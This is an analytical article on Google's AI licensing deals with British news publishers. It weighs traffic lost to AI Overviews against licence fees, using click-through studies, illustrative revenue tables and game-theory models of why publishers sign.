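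Still, companies often buy rights in bundles for more ordinary reasons, such as saving time in negotiations. Kint also represents publishers, and he does not claim in Ponsford's article to have seen a UK contract. Some of the contracts may list separate fees without outsiders knowing. Google is also running another scheme that prices individual contributions, which is hard to reconcile with a determination never to do so.

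### Paying by contribution

Unlike the News AI pilot, the AI contribution pilot pays publishers by how much their content contributes to AI answers. People familiar with the tests told The Information that about 100 digital publishers were taking part. *Google Paying About 100 Publishers 0.1% Of Ad Revenue* (Schwartz, 2026) lists the AI products involved as AI Overviews, AI Mode and Gemini. The pilot appears to be the grounding scheme that Google described in its June policy paper.

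Suppose the newspaper with the swimming pool story had joined. A resident asks AI Mode when the pool will close, and the model writes an answer from the newspaper's article and a page on the council's website. The newspaper earns something if Google judges that the article contributed significantly to the answer. If nobody asks about the pool, the newspaper earns nothing from the story. Under a fixed annual fee, it would receive the same amount whether or not anyone asked.

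The payments vary widely. One publisher earned more than $1 million over a year and another had received about $50,000 to $60,000, according to Slashdot's *Google Reportedly Tests Paying Publishers For AI Search Results* (2026), which relays The Information's figures.

Participants also struggle to predict their payments. *Google tests AI payments to publishers, but payouts vary widely* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that they find it difficult to track their earnings from month to month in Search Console, Google's tool for site owners. Google runs the product, decides which contributions count and supplies the figures, so a publisher that disputes the figures has little to check them against. Davies and Guaglione found critics sceptical of the scheme even as Google expanded it.

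Schwartz, also citing The Information, puts the payments at about one-tenth of 1% of the publishers' advertising revenue. This can't be true of every participant, because the one that earned more than $1 million would need over $1 billion a year in advertising revenue, which very few publishers have. The percentage is more likely an average or a typical case.

Even as a rough guide, 0.1% is very low. UK news and magazine brands earned £1.1 billion from advertising in 2025. If Google extended the scheme to all of them at this rate, it would pay them £1.1 million in total, about as much as a single national publisher used to get from Showcase.

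The Guardian and the FT each reportedly get at least that much from their fixed contracts. Either Google is paying them for much more than grounding, or its measure of contribution undervalues grounding, or both. The fixed contracts reportedly include training and a promise not to sue, which the contribution payments are not known to cover. Google also has an obvious interest in a formula that produces low figures.

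The scheme therefore counts against the strict version of Kint's theory, in which Google refuses to put any price on journalism. It fits quite well with a looser version, in which a company worried about its margins could accept a price as long as it set the price itself. An early rate of this size would be a useful starting point for later negotiations.

### When the contracts come up for renewal

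If Google is mainly paying for display and delivery, renewal should depend on whether the features attract readers, especially since Google calls the programme a pilot. Publishers with a steady supply of exclusive or paywalled news would be in the best position, because Google would need new stories from them every day. Google would have much less reason to pay again for an archive it had already used for training.

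If Google is paying for legal peace, renewal depends on the courts and regulators. Ponsford's source expects the deals to "go away", presumably once Google has less to fear. The Commission may have reached a decision by the time The Guardian's contract runs out. A victory for Google would make a publisher's promise not to sue less valuable. A defeat could make that promise more valuable for a while, unless the Commission or a court required Google to pay, in which case publishers would no longer depend on it choosing to do so.

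Of these theories, Kint's gives publishers the most reason to expect Google to keep paying, but on worse terms. He calls the AI deals "the same playbook" as Showcase, which suggests that Google will follow this package with another that covers more rights for a similar fee. If Google let a publisher sell grounding alone, at a stated, negotiated price, that would be good evidence against him.

Google could also move its partners from fixed fees to payment by contribution when their contracts expire. It has not said it plans to, but the change would fit its stated view that grounding deserves payment and training on open pages does not. At the rates reported so far, most publishers would be paid much less. The highest payment reported under that model, more than $1 million in a year, is close to the bottom of the range reported for The Guardian and the FT.

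## Does the money make up for lost traffic?

Whether a fee of a few million pounds a year is generous depends on how many readers Google's AI answers keep away from a publisher's site and how much those readers were worth. Nearly everyone who has measured the effect finds that people click less when an AI Overview appears. Estimates of the drop range from 18% to 89%, partly because they measure different things.

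### Clicks on the results page

Most of the measurements use the click-through rate, the share of a link's appearances that lead to a click. Advanced Web Ranking, which sells software for monitoring search rankings, compares results pages with and without Overviews in its monthly *Google Organic CTR Study*. In its US data for July 2026, the first result's rate was 20.02% without an Overview and 9.69% with one, or 52% lower. Overviews appeared on 43% of desktop results pages. Drecksler (2026) writes that Similarweb, a web analytics firm, also reported 43% this year, up from 15% a year earlier.

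Advanced Web Ranking uses real clicks recorded in Google's Search Console, but the two rates come from different searches. Google shows Overviews more often for questions, and somebody who asks how long to boil an egg might not have clicked on anything even without one. The gap between the rates also changes within weeks, so July's figure is a poor guide to a whole year.

Ahrefs, another search software company, instead followed 300,000 search terms over time in *AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 58%*. For terms that triggered an Overview in December 2025, the first result's desktop click-through rate had fallen to 1.6%, from 7.3% in December 2023, before Overviews existed. But the rate for informational searches without an Overview had also nearly halved, from 7.6% to 3.9%. Ahrefs assumed that the first group's rate would have fallen in the same proportion without Overviews, to 3.7%, and attributed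 only the remaining drop, 58%, to Overviews. That estimate depends on the assumption being right. The comparison also suggests that something else substantially reduced clicks over those two years.

The Pew Research Center's *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025, covering nearly 69,000 different searches. Only 18% of searches produced an Overview. People clicked on a search result in 15% of visits to pages without an Overview and 8% of visits to pages with one. They clicked on a source cited in the Overview in just 1% of visits to pages with one. The difference in clicks on results remained after the researchers accounted for query length and form and each person's habits, though they say the data cannot establish cause. They collected the results pages in April, so some people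 may have seen a slightly different page in March. Google dismissed Pew's findings as the product of "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", PPC Land reports.

An experiment is needed to separate the effect of the Overview from the effect of the question. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) describes one with 1,065 desktop Chrome users in the US, who were recruited in January 2026 and installed a browser extension for two weeks. For one randomly chosen group, the extension hid every Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. A control group saw Google as usual. More than 95% of people in the two groups either noticed no change or weren't sure.

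In the revised results, people whose Overviews were hidden made 0.62 clicks per search on searches that would have shown one. The control group made 0.37, which is 39.8% fewer. On searches that triggered no Overview, the groups behaved alike, as expected if the extension changed nothing else. In the April draft, the whole effect came from Overviews at the very top of the page, which cut clicks by 47%, close to Advanced Web Ranking's 52%.

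This is the best evidence available, but it covers American desktop users and does not separate news from other websites. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) compared English Wikipedia articles with their counterparts in other languages and also found a causal reduction in search traffic. Agarwal and Sen note that such a design can't rule out some other change that affected English pages at the same time.

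British evidence on clicks is thinner. In 2025 DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, told the CMA that its desktop click-through rate fell by 89% from 25.2% when an Overview appeared, which would leave it below 3%, according to Campaign Asia's *'The weather is changing'*. DMG was asking for a crackdown on Google's AI tools, and its figure describes one company's links. *'First tremors' of AI earthquake showing in digital revenue hit* (Tobitt, 2026) reported a much smaller effect. In a survey for the Association of Online Publishers (AOP), a UK trade body, users were 18% less likely to click through. People are not very good at remembering what they clicked on, so the survey probably deserves less weight than the browsing data.

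Goodwin (2026), in *Google Position 1 CTR fell 44% in 2026*, reports that the click-through rate for the first result fell 88% on desktop but only 3% on mobile. On desktop the second result now has a higher rate than the first, which is odd enough to suggest that a change in page layout or in how clicks are counted explains some of the drop. But if the mobile figure is even roughly right, desktop studies overstate the damage to a newspaper whose readers mostly use phones.

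### Visits to publishers

Publishers' traffic has fallen by less than the click studies might suggest, partly because most searches still show no Overview. The largest dataset comes from Chartbeat, which supplies audience-tracking software to news sites. Reuters Institute's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%* used its figures for more than 2,500 sites worldwide, where visits from Google Search fell by 33% and visits from Google Discover by 21% between November 2024 and November 2025. The institute also surveyed 280 media leaders, who forecast that search referrals would fall another 43% over three years.

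Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) cites another set of Chartbeat figures, in which search referrals fell over two years by 60% for small publishers (those with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day), 47% for medium-sized ones and 22% for large ones. The large group includes the Guardian, the Financial Times and any other publisher likely to get millions from Google.

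Earlier Chartbeat data, reported in Search Engine Roundtable's *Chartbeat*, showed search providing a fairly steady 19% of publishers' traffic up to July 2025, compared with 15.5% in January 2019. That figure included Discover and measured share of traffic, which can hold steady while the number of visits drops. The data also stopped four months before the end of the period in which the Reuters Institute found a 33% fall.

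An American sample also shows a milder decline. Press Gazette reports that Digital Content Next found a median fall of 10% in search referrals among 19 member publishers in 2025. The fall was 7% for news brands and 14% for other brands.

The main UK study covers eight large publishing groups and 10.8 billion page views. Reeves (2026), in *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve*, reports that visits from Google Search fell by 7.1% between the first and second quarters of 2025. News publishers lost around 5%, while consumer and business-to-business publishers lost 18%. Reeves, who runs the AOP, thinks news publishers lost less because Google restricts AI Overviews more tightly on news than on general information. Traffic to guides and how-to articles fell by more than 20%, while traffic to opinion pieces rose by 4%.

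The headline claim that traffic will halve by the third quarter of 2027 assumes that it will keep falling by 7.1% a quarter, as it did in the quarter measured. Ten such falls would leave just under half. At the 5% that news publishers lost, traffic wouldn't halve until the second half of 2028. But a single quarter can't show a trend, since readers' interests change with the season and the news. In the same quarter, travel traffic rose by 22% and sport by 37%, and AI probably had little to do with either.

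Some sites have fared far worse. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites the music site Stereogum, which blames Overviews for the loss of 70% of its advertising revenue, and The Planet D, a travel blog that closed after its traffic fell by 90%. These cases show that a site can suffer badly, but they may not be typical, because sites that did fine are less likely to make the news. Stereogum's case also rests on its own account of the cause.

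In February 2026 Arun Venkataraman, who leads Google's research partnerships with the news industry, said that Google's internal data showed no decrease in total referrals from search. Tobitt reports that he said the visits were going to a wider range of sites, and that charts like Chartbeat's tracked a limited number of publishers or a particular market. Google could be right, because it can see the entire web and Chartbeat can't, but that is little comfort to the publishers it is asking to sign. And if visits were simply moving from big publishers to small ones, the small sites in Chartbeat's data should have done better than the large ones, but they did much worse. Google could settle the matter by publishing its figures.

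So far, income has not fallen as much as visits. AOP members' digital revenue fell by nearly 5% to £152.9 million in the first quarter of 2026, from £160.2 million a year earlier, according to The Media Leader. But display advertising, the income that depends most directly on page views, rose by 5.1%, while the steep falls were in areas such as audio and classified advertisements. Condé Nast, the American magazine company, increased its revenue in 2025 even though search had shrunk from a majority of its visits to a quarter, according to PPC Land. It relied on subscriptions, events and licensing.

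### Are the remaining clicks better?

Google also says the remaining clicks are worth more. Liz Reid, who runs its search products, has called clicks from AI Overviews "higher-quality", meaning that these visitors stay longer and are more likely to buy. This is plausible, because an Overview might satisfy people who wanted one fact, so that those who still click are the ones who wanted to read.

The average visit was not longer in the group that saw Overviews, according to Agarwal and Sen's account of the experiment's revised results. It should have been if Overviews mainly removed hurried visitors. PPC Land lists the three measures Agarwal and Sen used: whether people pressed the back button to return to Google, whether they left within ten seconds without doing anything, and how long they spent on the page. None differed meaningfully between the groups.

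When Overviews remove 39.8% of clicks, each remaining click has to be worth 66% more for a publisher to earn the same. If the loss is 52%, as Advanced Web Ranking found, each has to be worth slightly more than double. The experiment did not track purchases or subscriptions, so Google could still be right about those, but it has not released the data that would show it.

### What the lost visits might be worth

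No publisher has disclosed enough data to calculate its loss, so the following example uses a made-up site and, in the first case, Advanced Web Ranking's figures.

Suppose the site would get 500 million visits a year from Google if there were no Overviews, and earns £15 per thousand visits. If searches with and without Overviews are otherwise alike, the site loses about 22% of its search visits (43% × 52%). That is 112 million visits, worth roughly £1.7 million a year.

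The assumption that the searches are otherwise alike roughly holds for clicks in the experiment, at least across the web as a whole. In the April draft, with Overviews hidden, people made 0.61 clicks per search where an Overview would have appeared and between 0.63 and 0.66 on the rest. The revised experiment's figures, a 39.8% fall on 41% of searches, give a smaller loss of about 16%.

The other inputs matter more. A publisher of breaking news might face Overviews on only 20% of its searches, while a publisher of recipes and household advice might face them on 70%. A subscription site gets fewer visits from search but can earn much more from each. If one visit in 2,000 leads to a subscription worth £150 in its first year, subscriptions add £75 per thousand visits, for a total of £90 with advertising. People satisfied by an Overview were probably less likely than others to subscribe, so the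 last row of the table assumes they were a quarter as likely.

| Illustrative site | Potential search visits a year | Searches with an Overview | Fall in clicks on those searches | Income per 1,000 lost visits | Loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising, Advanced Web Ranking's figures | 500m | 43% | 52% | £15 | £1.7m |
| Advertising, the experiment's figures | 500m | 41% | 39.8% | £15 | £1.2m |
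| Advertising, mostly breaking news | 500m | 20% | 40% | £15 | £0.6m |
| Advertising, mostly guides and advice | 500m | 70% | 52% | £15 | £2.7m |
| Subscription, lost visitors as likely to subscribe | 100m | 43% | 52% | £90 | £2.0m |
| Subscription, lost visitors a quarter as likely | 100m | 43% | 52% | £34 | £0.8m |

All of these losses are below £3 million, so a fee in the middle of the single-figure millions reported for The Guardian and the FT would cover any of them. A fee of £1 million would cover only two of the six. Losses also scale with the size of the site, so an advertising-funded group with 2 billion potential visits would lose about £6.7 million on the first row's assumptions. Nobody has reported what Google offers a group like that.

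The table leaves out AI Mode, which may cost publishers more. In the experiment, people the extension sent to AI Mode made 0.36 clicks per search, compared with 0.53 in the control group. Many participants dropped out or found ways around it, so this comparison is only suggestive. Overviews could also become more common during a two-year contract. If they reached 60% of searches, the first site's loss would grow to £2.3 million, but a fixed fee would not rise unless the contract provided for it.

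### What signing changes

A publisher deciding whether to sign needs a different calculation from the one in the table, because most of the traffic loss happens whether or not it signs. If the local newspaper refuses Google's offer and withholds its story about the swimming pool, residents can still learn from AI Mode that the pool is closing in March, because the information is also on the council's website or in a rival paper. The newspaper then loses the visit and receives no fee.

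So the value of a deal is the difference between what the publisher earns if it signs and what it earns if it refuses. The first site in the table would earn £7.5 million a year from search without Overviews and earns £5.8 million with them. If Google offers £3 million and the site loses the £1.7 million whether or not it signs, signing leaves it with £8.8 million and refusing leaves it with £5.8 million. The deal is therefore worth the full £3 million, and subtracting the £1.7 million loss from the fee would undervalue it at £1.3 million.

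The same reasoning applies when the fee looks far too small. Refusing an offer of £3 million would not bring back the £6.7 million that the larger group loses, even if the group felt insulted by the offer.

Ponsford's unnamed major publisher described its decision as weighing the traffic it was losing to AI Overviews against the revenue it would gain. That comparison is a reasonable way to judge whether Google's money makes up for the lost traffic, but not whether to accept the money, because the publisher would lose that traffic even without the contract. The publisher may not have meant the description literally.

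Signing could still affect traffic. Tobitt (2026), in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*, reported that the new deals prevent publishers from opting out. If so, a publisher that signs gives up whatever it would have gained from withholding its work.

For a publisher acting alone, that gain may be small or negative. Agarwal and Sen found that citations in Overviews supplied about 8% of all clicks, and they doubt that a publisher will get much traffic whether it opts in or out. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) describes a site that opted out and may have seen a lift in its ordinary listings, which would have made up for some of the loss. If AI features supply 8% to 21% of the first site's remaining visits, opting out would cost it another £0.5 million to £1.2 million a year, less any such lift.

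Data from Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, show a similar pattern. According to Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews CTR shows early signs of recovery*, pages had a click-through rate of about 2.1% when an Overview cited them, 0.9% when one appeared without citing them, and 3.3% when there was no Overview. Google may cite pages that would have attracted more clicks anyway, so the citation may explain only part of the difference. A publisher would still prefer no Overview, but it can't prevent one on its own if Google can write it from another site's page.

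Withholding articles protects a publisher better when the journalism exists nowhere else. If a newspaper withholds an exclusive interview, Google has nothing to summarise until other outlets copy the story. A contract that gives Google exclusive or paywalled articles might therefore cause a loss that the publisher would otherwise have avoided. The table assumes that a subscriber is worth £150 in the first year, so a £3 million fee equals the income from 20,000 subscribers. The fee would be cancelled out if signing led 20,000 people a year to cancel or never subscribe because they could get enough of the paper's reporting from Google.

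That risk looks more serious for the FT than for a free site. It also depends on how much of a paywalled article Google may show. A short summary on the paper's own page in Google News might even attract subscribers.

The gain from an AI deal also depends on what happens to Google Showcase payments. If the AI fee replaces a £1 million Showcase payment, a £3 million contract brings in only £2 million more than the publisher had before. But if Google also ends Showcase for publishers that refuse, a publisher that signs receives £3 million more from Google than it would by refusing.

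Until recently publishers could do little of this with their own numbers, but Google has now started to report clicks from AI Overviews and AI Mode in Search Console. *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (Southern, 2026) described an early check of ten sites in which the combined click-through rate from the two AI features was less than half that of ordinary web search. *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad* (Schwartz, 2026) found that site owners were reporting a mix of worse, similar and better rates. A publisher can use the Search Console figures to see how many visits it would put at risk by leaving the AI features, but they don't include the visits it never got because an Overview had already answered the question.

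Some losses are also hard to measure in money. Agarwal and Sen argue that licence fees can replace some advertising revenue but not the direct relationship with readers, data about what they like, or the chance to turn occasional visitors into subscribers. They add that publishers could become heavily dependent on Google for income. In the first example, the remaining search visits still bring in nearly twice as much as a £3 million fee, and Buttle (2026), in *Google may buy publishers time*, expects Google to remain an important source of traffic for years. A publisher that signs would therefore rely on Google for both licence fees and traffic.

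### What other AI companies pay

The fees reported for The Guardian and the FT look small next to the biggest AI deals elsewhere. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Amazon would pay The New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year. In 2024 it reported that OpenAI's five-year deal with News Corp, the Journal's parent company, could be worth more than $250 million, or about $50 million a year. News Corp has since signed a deal with Meta worth up to $50 million a year, according to *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026).

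These are much larger companies, though. News Corp's agreement with OpenAI covers more than a dozen titles in the US, the UK and Australia, including The Wall Street Journal, The Times and The Sun. Divided equally among a dozen titles, $50 million a year is about $4 million each, well within the range reported for the two British papers. The Journal put Amazon's payments at nearly 1% of The New York Times's annual revenue. For a publisher with revenue of £300 million, the same share would be about £3 million.

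The rights differ too. Amazon can train its models on The New York Times's articles, including recipes and coverage from its sports site The Athletic, and can show summaries and short excerpts in products such as Alexa. Google reportedly gets training and grounding rights plus a no-sue clause. Part of the OpenAI sum comes as credits for OpenAI's technology, which are worth less than cash to a company that would not otherwise have bought it. OpenAI's five-year deal gives News Corp more certainty about its income, while Google's two-year term lets a publisher ask for more sooner if the market price rises.

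The other buyers also have a weaker bargaining position than Google. OpenAI and Amazon had never supplied a large share of the readers of The New York Times or News Corp, so either publisher could turn them down without losing its search traffic. Google already had the articles in its search index and controlled a large part of the audience, so one would expect it to pay less for the same rights.

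Signing with Google does not seem to stop a publisher from selling to others. The FT had a deal with OpenAI before it signed with Google. Earlier this year, Reach made a deal with Amazon that pays according to how much Amazon uses Reach's content for Alexa and the Nova model. If Google also pays Reach, then Reach now has two AI customers for much the same journalism, and its managers can compare prices that outsiders may not be able to see.

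## Why do publishers sign deals they think harm the industry?

Ponsford reports that publishers fume about Google at industry events and mostly agree that they must unite to demand fair payment for everyone, but many then sign deals in private. An adviser to major publishers on AI strategy told him that this was a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best individual choice leaves them all worse off than if they had cooperated. The adviser also called Google's approach "divide and rule".

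Some publishers that signed may not think the deals are harmful. Ponsford quotes no signatory saying that they are. But a prisoner's dilemma could explain why publishers signed even if they all thought the deals were bad for the industry.

### Two prisoners, two publishers

In Ponsford's version, two accused conspirators each get a separate offer of a shorter sentence. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If both give evidence, each serves two years. If only one gives evidence, that one goes free and the other serves three years.

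Talking reduces a prisoner's sentence from one year to zero if their partner stays silent, and from three years to two if their partner talks. Both therefore talk and serve two years each, although they would have served only one year each if both had stayed silent.

Only the order of the prison sentences matters, not their exact lengths. A situation is a prisoner's dilemma if each player does best by betraying alone, second best if both cooperate, third best if both betray, and worst by cooperating alone.

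For a publisher, cooperating means refusing Google's offer and betraying means signing it. The figures in the following table are invented and represent everything a publisher earns through Google over two years, including fees and the value of visits.

| Invented example | Publisher B refuses | Publisher B signs |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher A refuses | A gets £6m, B gets £6m | A gets £2m, B gets £7m |
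| Publisher A signs | A gets £7m, B gets £2m | A gets £4m, B gets £4m |

If publisher B refuses, publisher A gets £7m by signing and £6m by refusing. If B signs, A gets £4m by signing and £2m by refusing. So A signs whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. Both sign and get £8m in total, but they would have got £12m if both had refused.

The adviser told Ponsford there was "no upside to saying no", because when one publisher opts out and its competitor has a deal, the competitor gets both Google's money and what little traffic is left. That is a good argument for signing once a competitor has signed, but it doesn't show that a publisher should sign if its competitors are holding out, so the situation may not be a prisoner's dilemma.

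### Would refusing together work?

Suppose that refusing together would bring each publisher £8m instead of £6m, and the other figures stay the same. Signing alone still pays £7m, so a publisher that trusts its rival to refuse now does better by refusing too, and trust is enough to solve the problem. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone.

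It may take a lot of trust, though. With these figures, A should refuse only if it thinks B is at least two-thirds likely to refuse. If there were ten publishers and a single defection would ruin the boycott, the tenth should sign even if each of the other nine were 95% likely to refuse, because the chance that all nine would refuse is only 63%. A real boycott could probably survive a few defections, which would make it easier to sustain.

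At the other extreme, Google might pay a united industry no more than a divided one. If both publishers refused and gained nothing by it, they might have £2m each instead of the £4m they would get by signing. Signing would then cost the industry nothing, so there would be no dilemma.

These cases differ in how likely a joint refusal is to win better terms. Suppose success is worth £10m to each publisher and failure leaves each with £2m. The next table uses these invented figures and keeps £7m for signing alone and £4m each for signing together.

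| Chance that refusing together succeeds | Average result for each publisher | Kind of situation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | £2.8m | Signing costs the industry nothing |
| 50% | £6m | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 75% | £8m | Assurance game |

The situation becomes a prisoner's dilemma when a boycott's chance of success passes 25%, and an assurance game when it passes 62.5%. Two publishers could therefore agree about everything Google is doing but disagree about whether signing is a betrayal, because only one of them thinks a boycott would work. Average payoffs also make refusing look better than it is for a publisher that can't afford a bad year, which would want better odds before giving up a guaranteed fee.

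Nobody knows how likely publishers are to win the fight over payment with Google. Google's evidence to the House of Lords in January suggests the odds are low, because the company said it would not pay to train on open web pages. Digiday took this to mean that parts of the fight were "effectively over". But companies often sound firm before a negotiation. Google had also treated a separate opt-out from AI summaries as unacceptable, and the CMA has since required one.

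The closest test of collective bargaining is in Denmark, where almost the whole news industry negotiates through one organisation. According to the Reuters Institute, it has won only interim agreements with Google, covering search snippets, while they argue about the price. The organisation's chief executive, Karen Rønde, said that OpenAI and Gemini did not dispute training on Danish journalism "but they will not pay for it". Denmark's experience gives little reason to expect a quick victory, but it doesn't show that collective bargaining fails, since the talks with Google continue and the Danish group has taken OpenAI to court. A British boycott would also involve a much larger market, although Google could replace some British reporting with English-language articles from elsewhere.

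The tables also cover only one round of deals, but publishers will face this choice more than once. If they expected a new round every two years, A might refuse to sign now to keep B's cooperation later. In the original example, A gains £1m in the first round by signing alone. If B then signs in every later round, A loses £2m each time, because it gets £4m instead of £6m. Cooperation can last if, after each round, the chance of another is at least one in three.

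The same adviser told Ponsford that in two years Google could have "completely won the consumer AI market", and then it would not have to pay publishers anything. A publisher that believes this has good reason to want a boycott now. But it is also strongly tempted to take the money while Google is still offering it, and has less reason to protect its reputation for a later round that may never come. Secret contracts also make a boycott harder to sustain, because publishers can't easily punish a defection they don't know about.

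### Buying signatures one at a time

Economists have studied a similar problem, in which a company makes separate offers to many customers or suppliers who would be better off if they all refused.

In the best-known version, a monopolist wants its customers to promise not to buy from a future rival. Economists associated with the University of Chicago argued that this would be unprofitable. Customers lose more from a monopoly than the monopolist gains, so they would demand more for their signatures than it could afford.

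Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (1991), in *Naked Exclusion*, found a gap in that argument. In their example, a rival needs 15 of 100 customers to operate at an efficient scale, so the monopolist can keep it out by signing up 86. A customer who expects at least 86 others to sign also expects the rival to stay away, and so gains nothing by refusing. Everyone may therefore sign for little or no payment.

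They also show that a company can get this result by approaching customers one at a time, if everyone can see who has signed. Suppose the monopolist needs 90 of 100 customers to sign. Keeping the rival out would earn it 10 from each of the 100 customers, or 1,000 in total, and would cost each customer 14. Fully compensating 90 customers would cost 1,260, more than the monopolist stands to earn.

But suppose the monopolist has already paid 70 customers in full, at a cost of 980. It can't get that money back, and it needs only 20 more signatures from the remaining 30 customers. If ten of those refuse, it will still be willing to pay the other 20 in full, because that costs 280 and secures 300 in profit from the 30. The ten can see that refusing won't stop it, so they might as well sign for nothing. Reasoning backwards, the first 70 can see that the monopolist will succeed whatever any one of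 them does, so they sign for nothing too, and it never has to spend the 980.

Unlike the contracts in this model, Google's reported contracts don't seem to stop publishers selling to other AI companies. Here a boycott, rather than a rival company, needs enough holdouts to succeed. If Google can still write good answers after a handful of newspapers withdraw, each newspaper may conclude that its own refusal would change nothing.

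*Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) shows that the logic is more general. In the model, one party, the principal, offers contracts to many others. If each signature harms the people who don't sign, refusing becomes less attractive as more people sign, so the principal can pay signers less. The principal therefore tends to make more deals than would be best for all the parties together. This holds whether the principal is buying or selling.

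This effect can be large, as the example of the two invented publishers shows. While B is holding out, A can get £6m by refusing, so Google has to make signing worth more than that. Once B has signed, A gets only £2m by refusing, so anything above £2m is enough. Google could cut both fees by £1.9m, leaving each publisher with £2.1m, and both would still sign if each expected the other to. But at those lower fees, a publisher that signed alone would get only £5.1m, so two publishers that trusted each other would refuse and keep £6m each.

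One of Segal's examples is the "yellow dog" contract, in which a worker agrees not to join a trade union. Each worker who signs weakens the union that might have raised everyone's wages. This is probably a closer parallel to the publishers' position than a monopolist shutting out a rival, because the publishers stand to lose their joint bargaining power.

### What secrecy adds

A company can also divide people by fully compensating some of them and exploiting the rest. Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston worked out in 2000 when this is profitable. If a monopolist needs signatures from only 60 of the 100 customers, it can pay those 60 the full 14 each and give the other 40 nothing. It spends 840 and brings in 1,000, and this works even if the customers coordinate as well as they can.

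*Naked Exclusion with Private Offers* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2016) found that secret offers usually make this harder. Suppose the company secretly offers 1 to a customer it had not planned to pay. That customer expects the 60 paid customers to sign anyway, so accepting 1 is better than getting nothing. The company can then drop one of the customers it was going to pay 14. It has the same incentive to replace each of the 60, so customers have no reason to expect it to pay them all in full.

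A company can exclude rivals at no cost, even when its deals are secret, if its customers mistrust one another. Each customer signs because it expects the others to sign. So if non-disclosure agreements help Google in this way, it is probably because publishers can't reassure one another, rather than because Google can hide generous payments to its favourites.

An experiment by Landeo and Spier (2009), also titled *Naked Exclusion*, supports the idea that communication matters. Participants played the seller and the buyers. When the seller had to make everyone the same offer, letting the buyers talk made exclusion less likely and the offers more generous. In the working-paper version of *Naked Exclusion*, this form of the game resembles a stag hunt. When the seller could treat buyers differently, letting them talk led it to make divide-and-rule offers instead. If Google is now sending every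 British publisher the same contract, the publishers could therefore benefit quite a lot from discussing it openly. Discussion would help less if Google can offer each publisher something different.

British publishers do talk to each other, at the events Ponsford describes and through their trade bodies, but a general complaint about Google is not a believable promise to turn down its money. Google also announces how many publications have joined its pilot, so publishers still deciding know that others have signed but not at what price. Rasmusen and colleagues noted that even receiving such an offer can persuade a customer that everyone else will accept, since the company would gain nothing from an offer that was going to fail.

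The theory fits The Guardian and the Financial Times less well. If mistrust alone explained their signatures, Google could have paid them almost nothing, but each reportedly gets millions of pounds a year. Either Google values the rights themselves or these two newspapers matter more than most. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer point out in slides from 2015 that a single buyer may be big enough to bring in a rival, which would give the incumbent a reason to pay that buyer more.

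Buttle (2025), in *Google's AI deals repeat Showcase playbook*, made a similar prediction days after the pilot began. He expected Google to "pick off the largest players" to set the norms of the market, then expand only as far as it needed more content. He also thought smaller publishers would probably get nothing. The pilot's growth since then is evidence against that second prediction, though some of the newer members may be small titles owned by large groups. Buttle, a former Financial Times employee, now works on SPUR, the publishers' coalition, so he has a stake in publishers acting together.

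In a reply also titled *Naked Exclusion*, Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) thanked Segal and Whinston for improving their analysis. They still thought exclusionary contracts could be profitable and harmful, but only "under certain limited conditions". That caution applies even more to Google's deals, because nobody has shown how many publishers would have to refuse to affect Google.

### Budgets, job cuts and lawsuits

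Many British publishers considering an offer already get an annual Showcase fee, and Kint expects those that lose it to cut newsroom jobs. If an editorial job costs £50,000 a year, a £1m fee would pay for 20 of them. A board can estimate those job losses now, but any reward for refusing a deal depends on what its competitors do.

The threat also means a boycott needs a higher chance of success to be worthwhile. Suppose Google would end Showcase for publishers that refuse, and this lowers the result of a failed boycott from £2m to £1m for each publisher. Refusing together then beats signing together only if the chance of success is above 33%, up from 25%. Google may not have to carry out the threat, as long as publishers believe it. Tobitt reported in July that Google had also threatened to exclude publishers from the pilot if they opted out of AI Overviews.

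Reach is an example of a large publisher under financial pressure. Its revenue fell 9% in the first half of this year, and its digital revenue fell 11% (VideoWeek, 2026). Piers North, its chief executive, said the company was assuming that Google traffic was "unlikely to recover". In September, four weeks before announcing its Google deal, Reach proposed cutting another 160 editorial jobs and closing three websites, including Kent Live (Tobitt, 2026).

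But Reach didn't need Google's money to survive. Tobitt (2026), in *Reach CEO Piers North says AI approach 'mixture of courtship and courts'*, reports that its 2025 revenue was £518.4 million and its profit was £104.7 million, up 2%. A 9% fall in revenue over a whole year would cost it about £47 million. Reach hasn't disclosed its fee, but even £9 million a year, near the top of the range reported for The Guardian and the Financial Times, would replace less than a fifth of that. The money might save some jobs, but it can't do much about the underlying decline.

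Suing Google instead would be expensive. A publisher that won might set a precedent that helped all its competitors while paying the whole bill itself, so each publisher would prefer somebody else to sue. The recent American rulings in Google's favour also make a lawsuit less attractive, even though they don't bind British courts.

The example of two publishers choosing at the same moment has become less realistic because the Guardian, the Financial Times and Reach have already signed. A British newspaper that gets an offer now knows that some of its competitors have Google's money, so it is mostly choosing whether to join them or refuse without them. The adviser's argument that refusing has no upside is strongest here, whether or not the situation began as a prisoner's dilemma.

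A publisher could still block Google altogether, but few seem ready to try. *People Inc not blocking Google 'at the moment'* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that People Inc, a large American magazine publisher, was not doing so in August. Its chief executive, Neil Vogel, said that what it got from Google was still worth having despite falling search traffic. American publishers operate under different rules, but a British publisher that still gets a useful number of visits from search would recognise his reasoning.

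### The case for signing

The publishers that have publicly explained why they signed don't describe themselves as trapped. Jon Slade, the Financial Times's chief executive, commended Google for "showing up to the debate and being prepared to listen and act", in remarks reported by Roush. He was also encouraged that people increasingly recognised the value of original reporting and human judgement, and he seemed to think the newspaper would learn from taking part.

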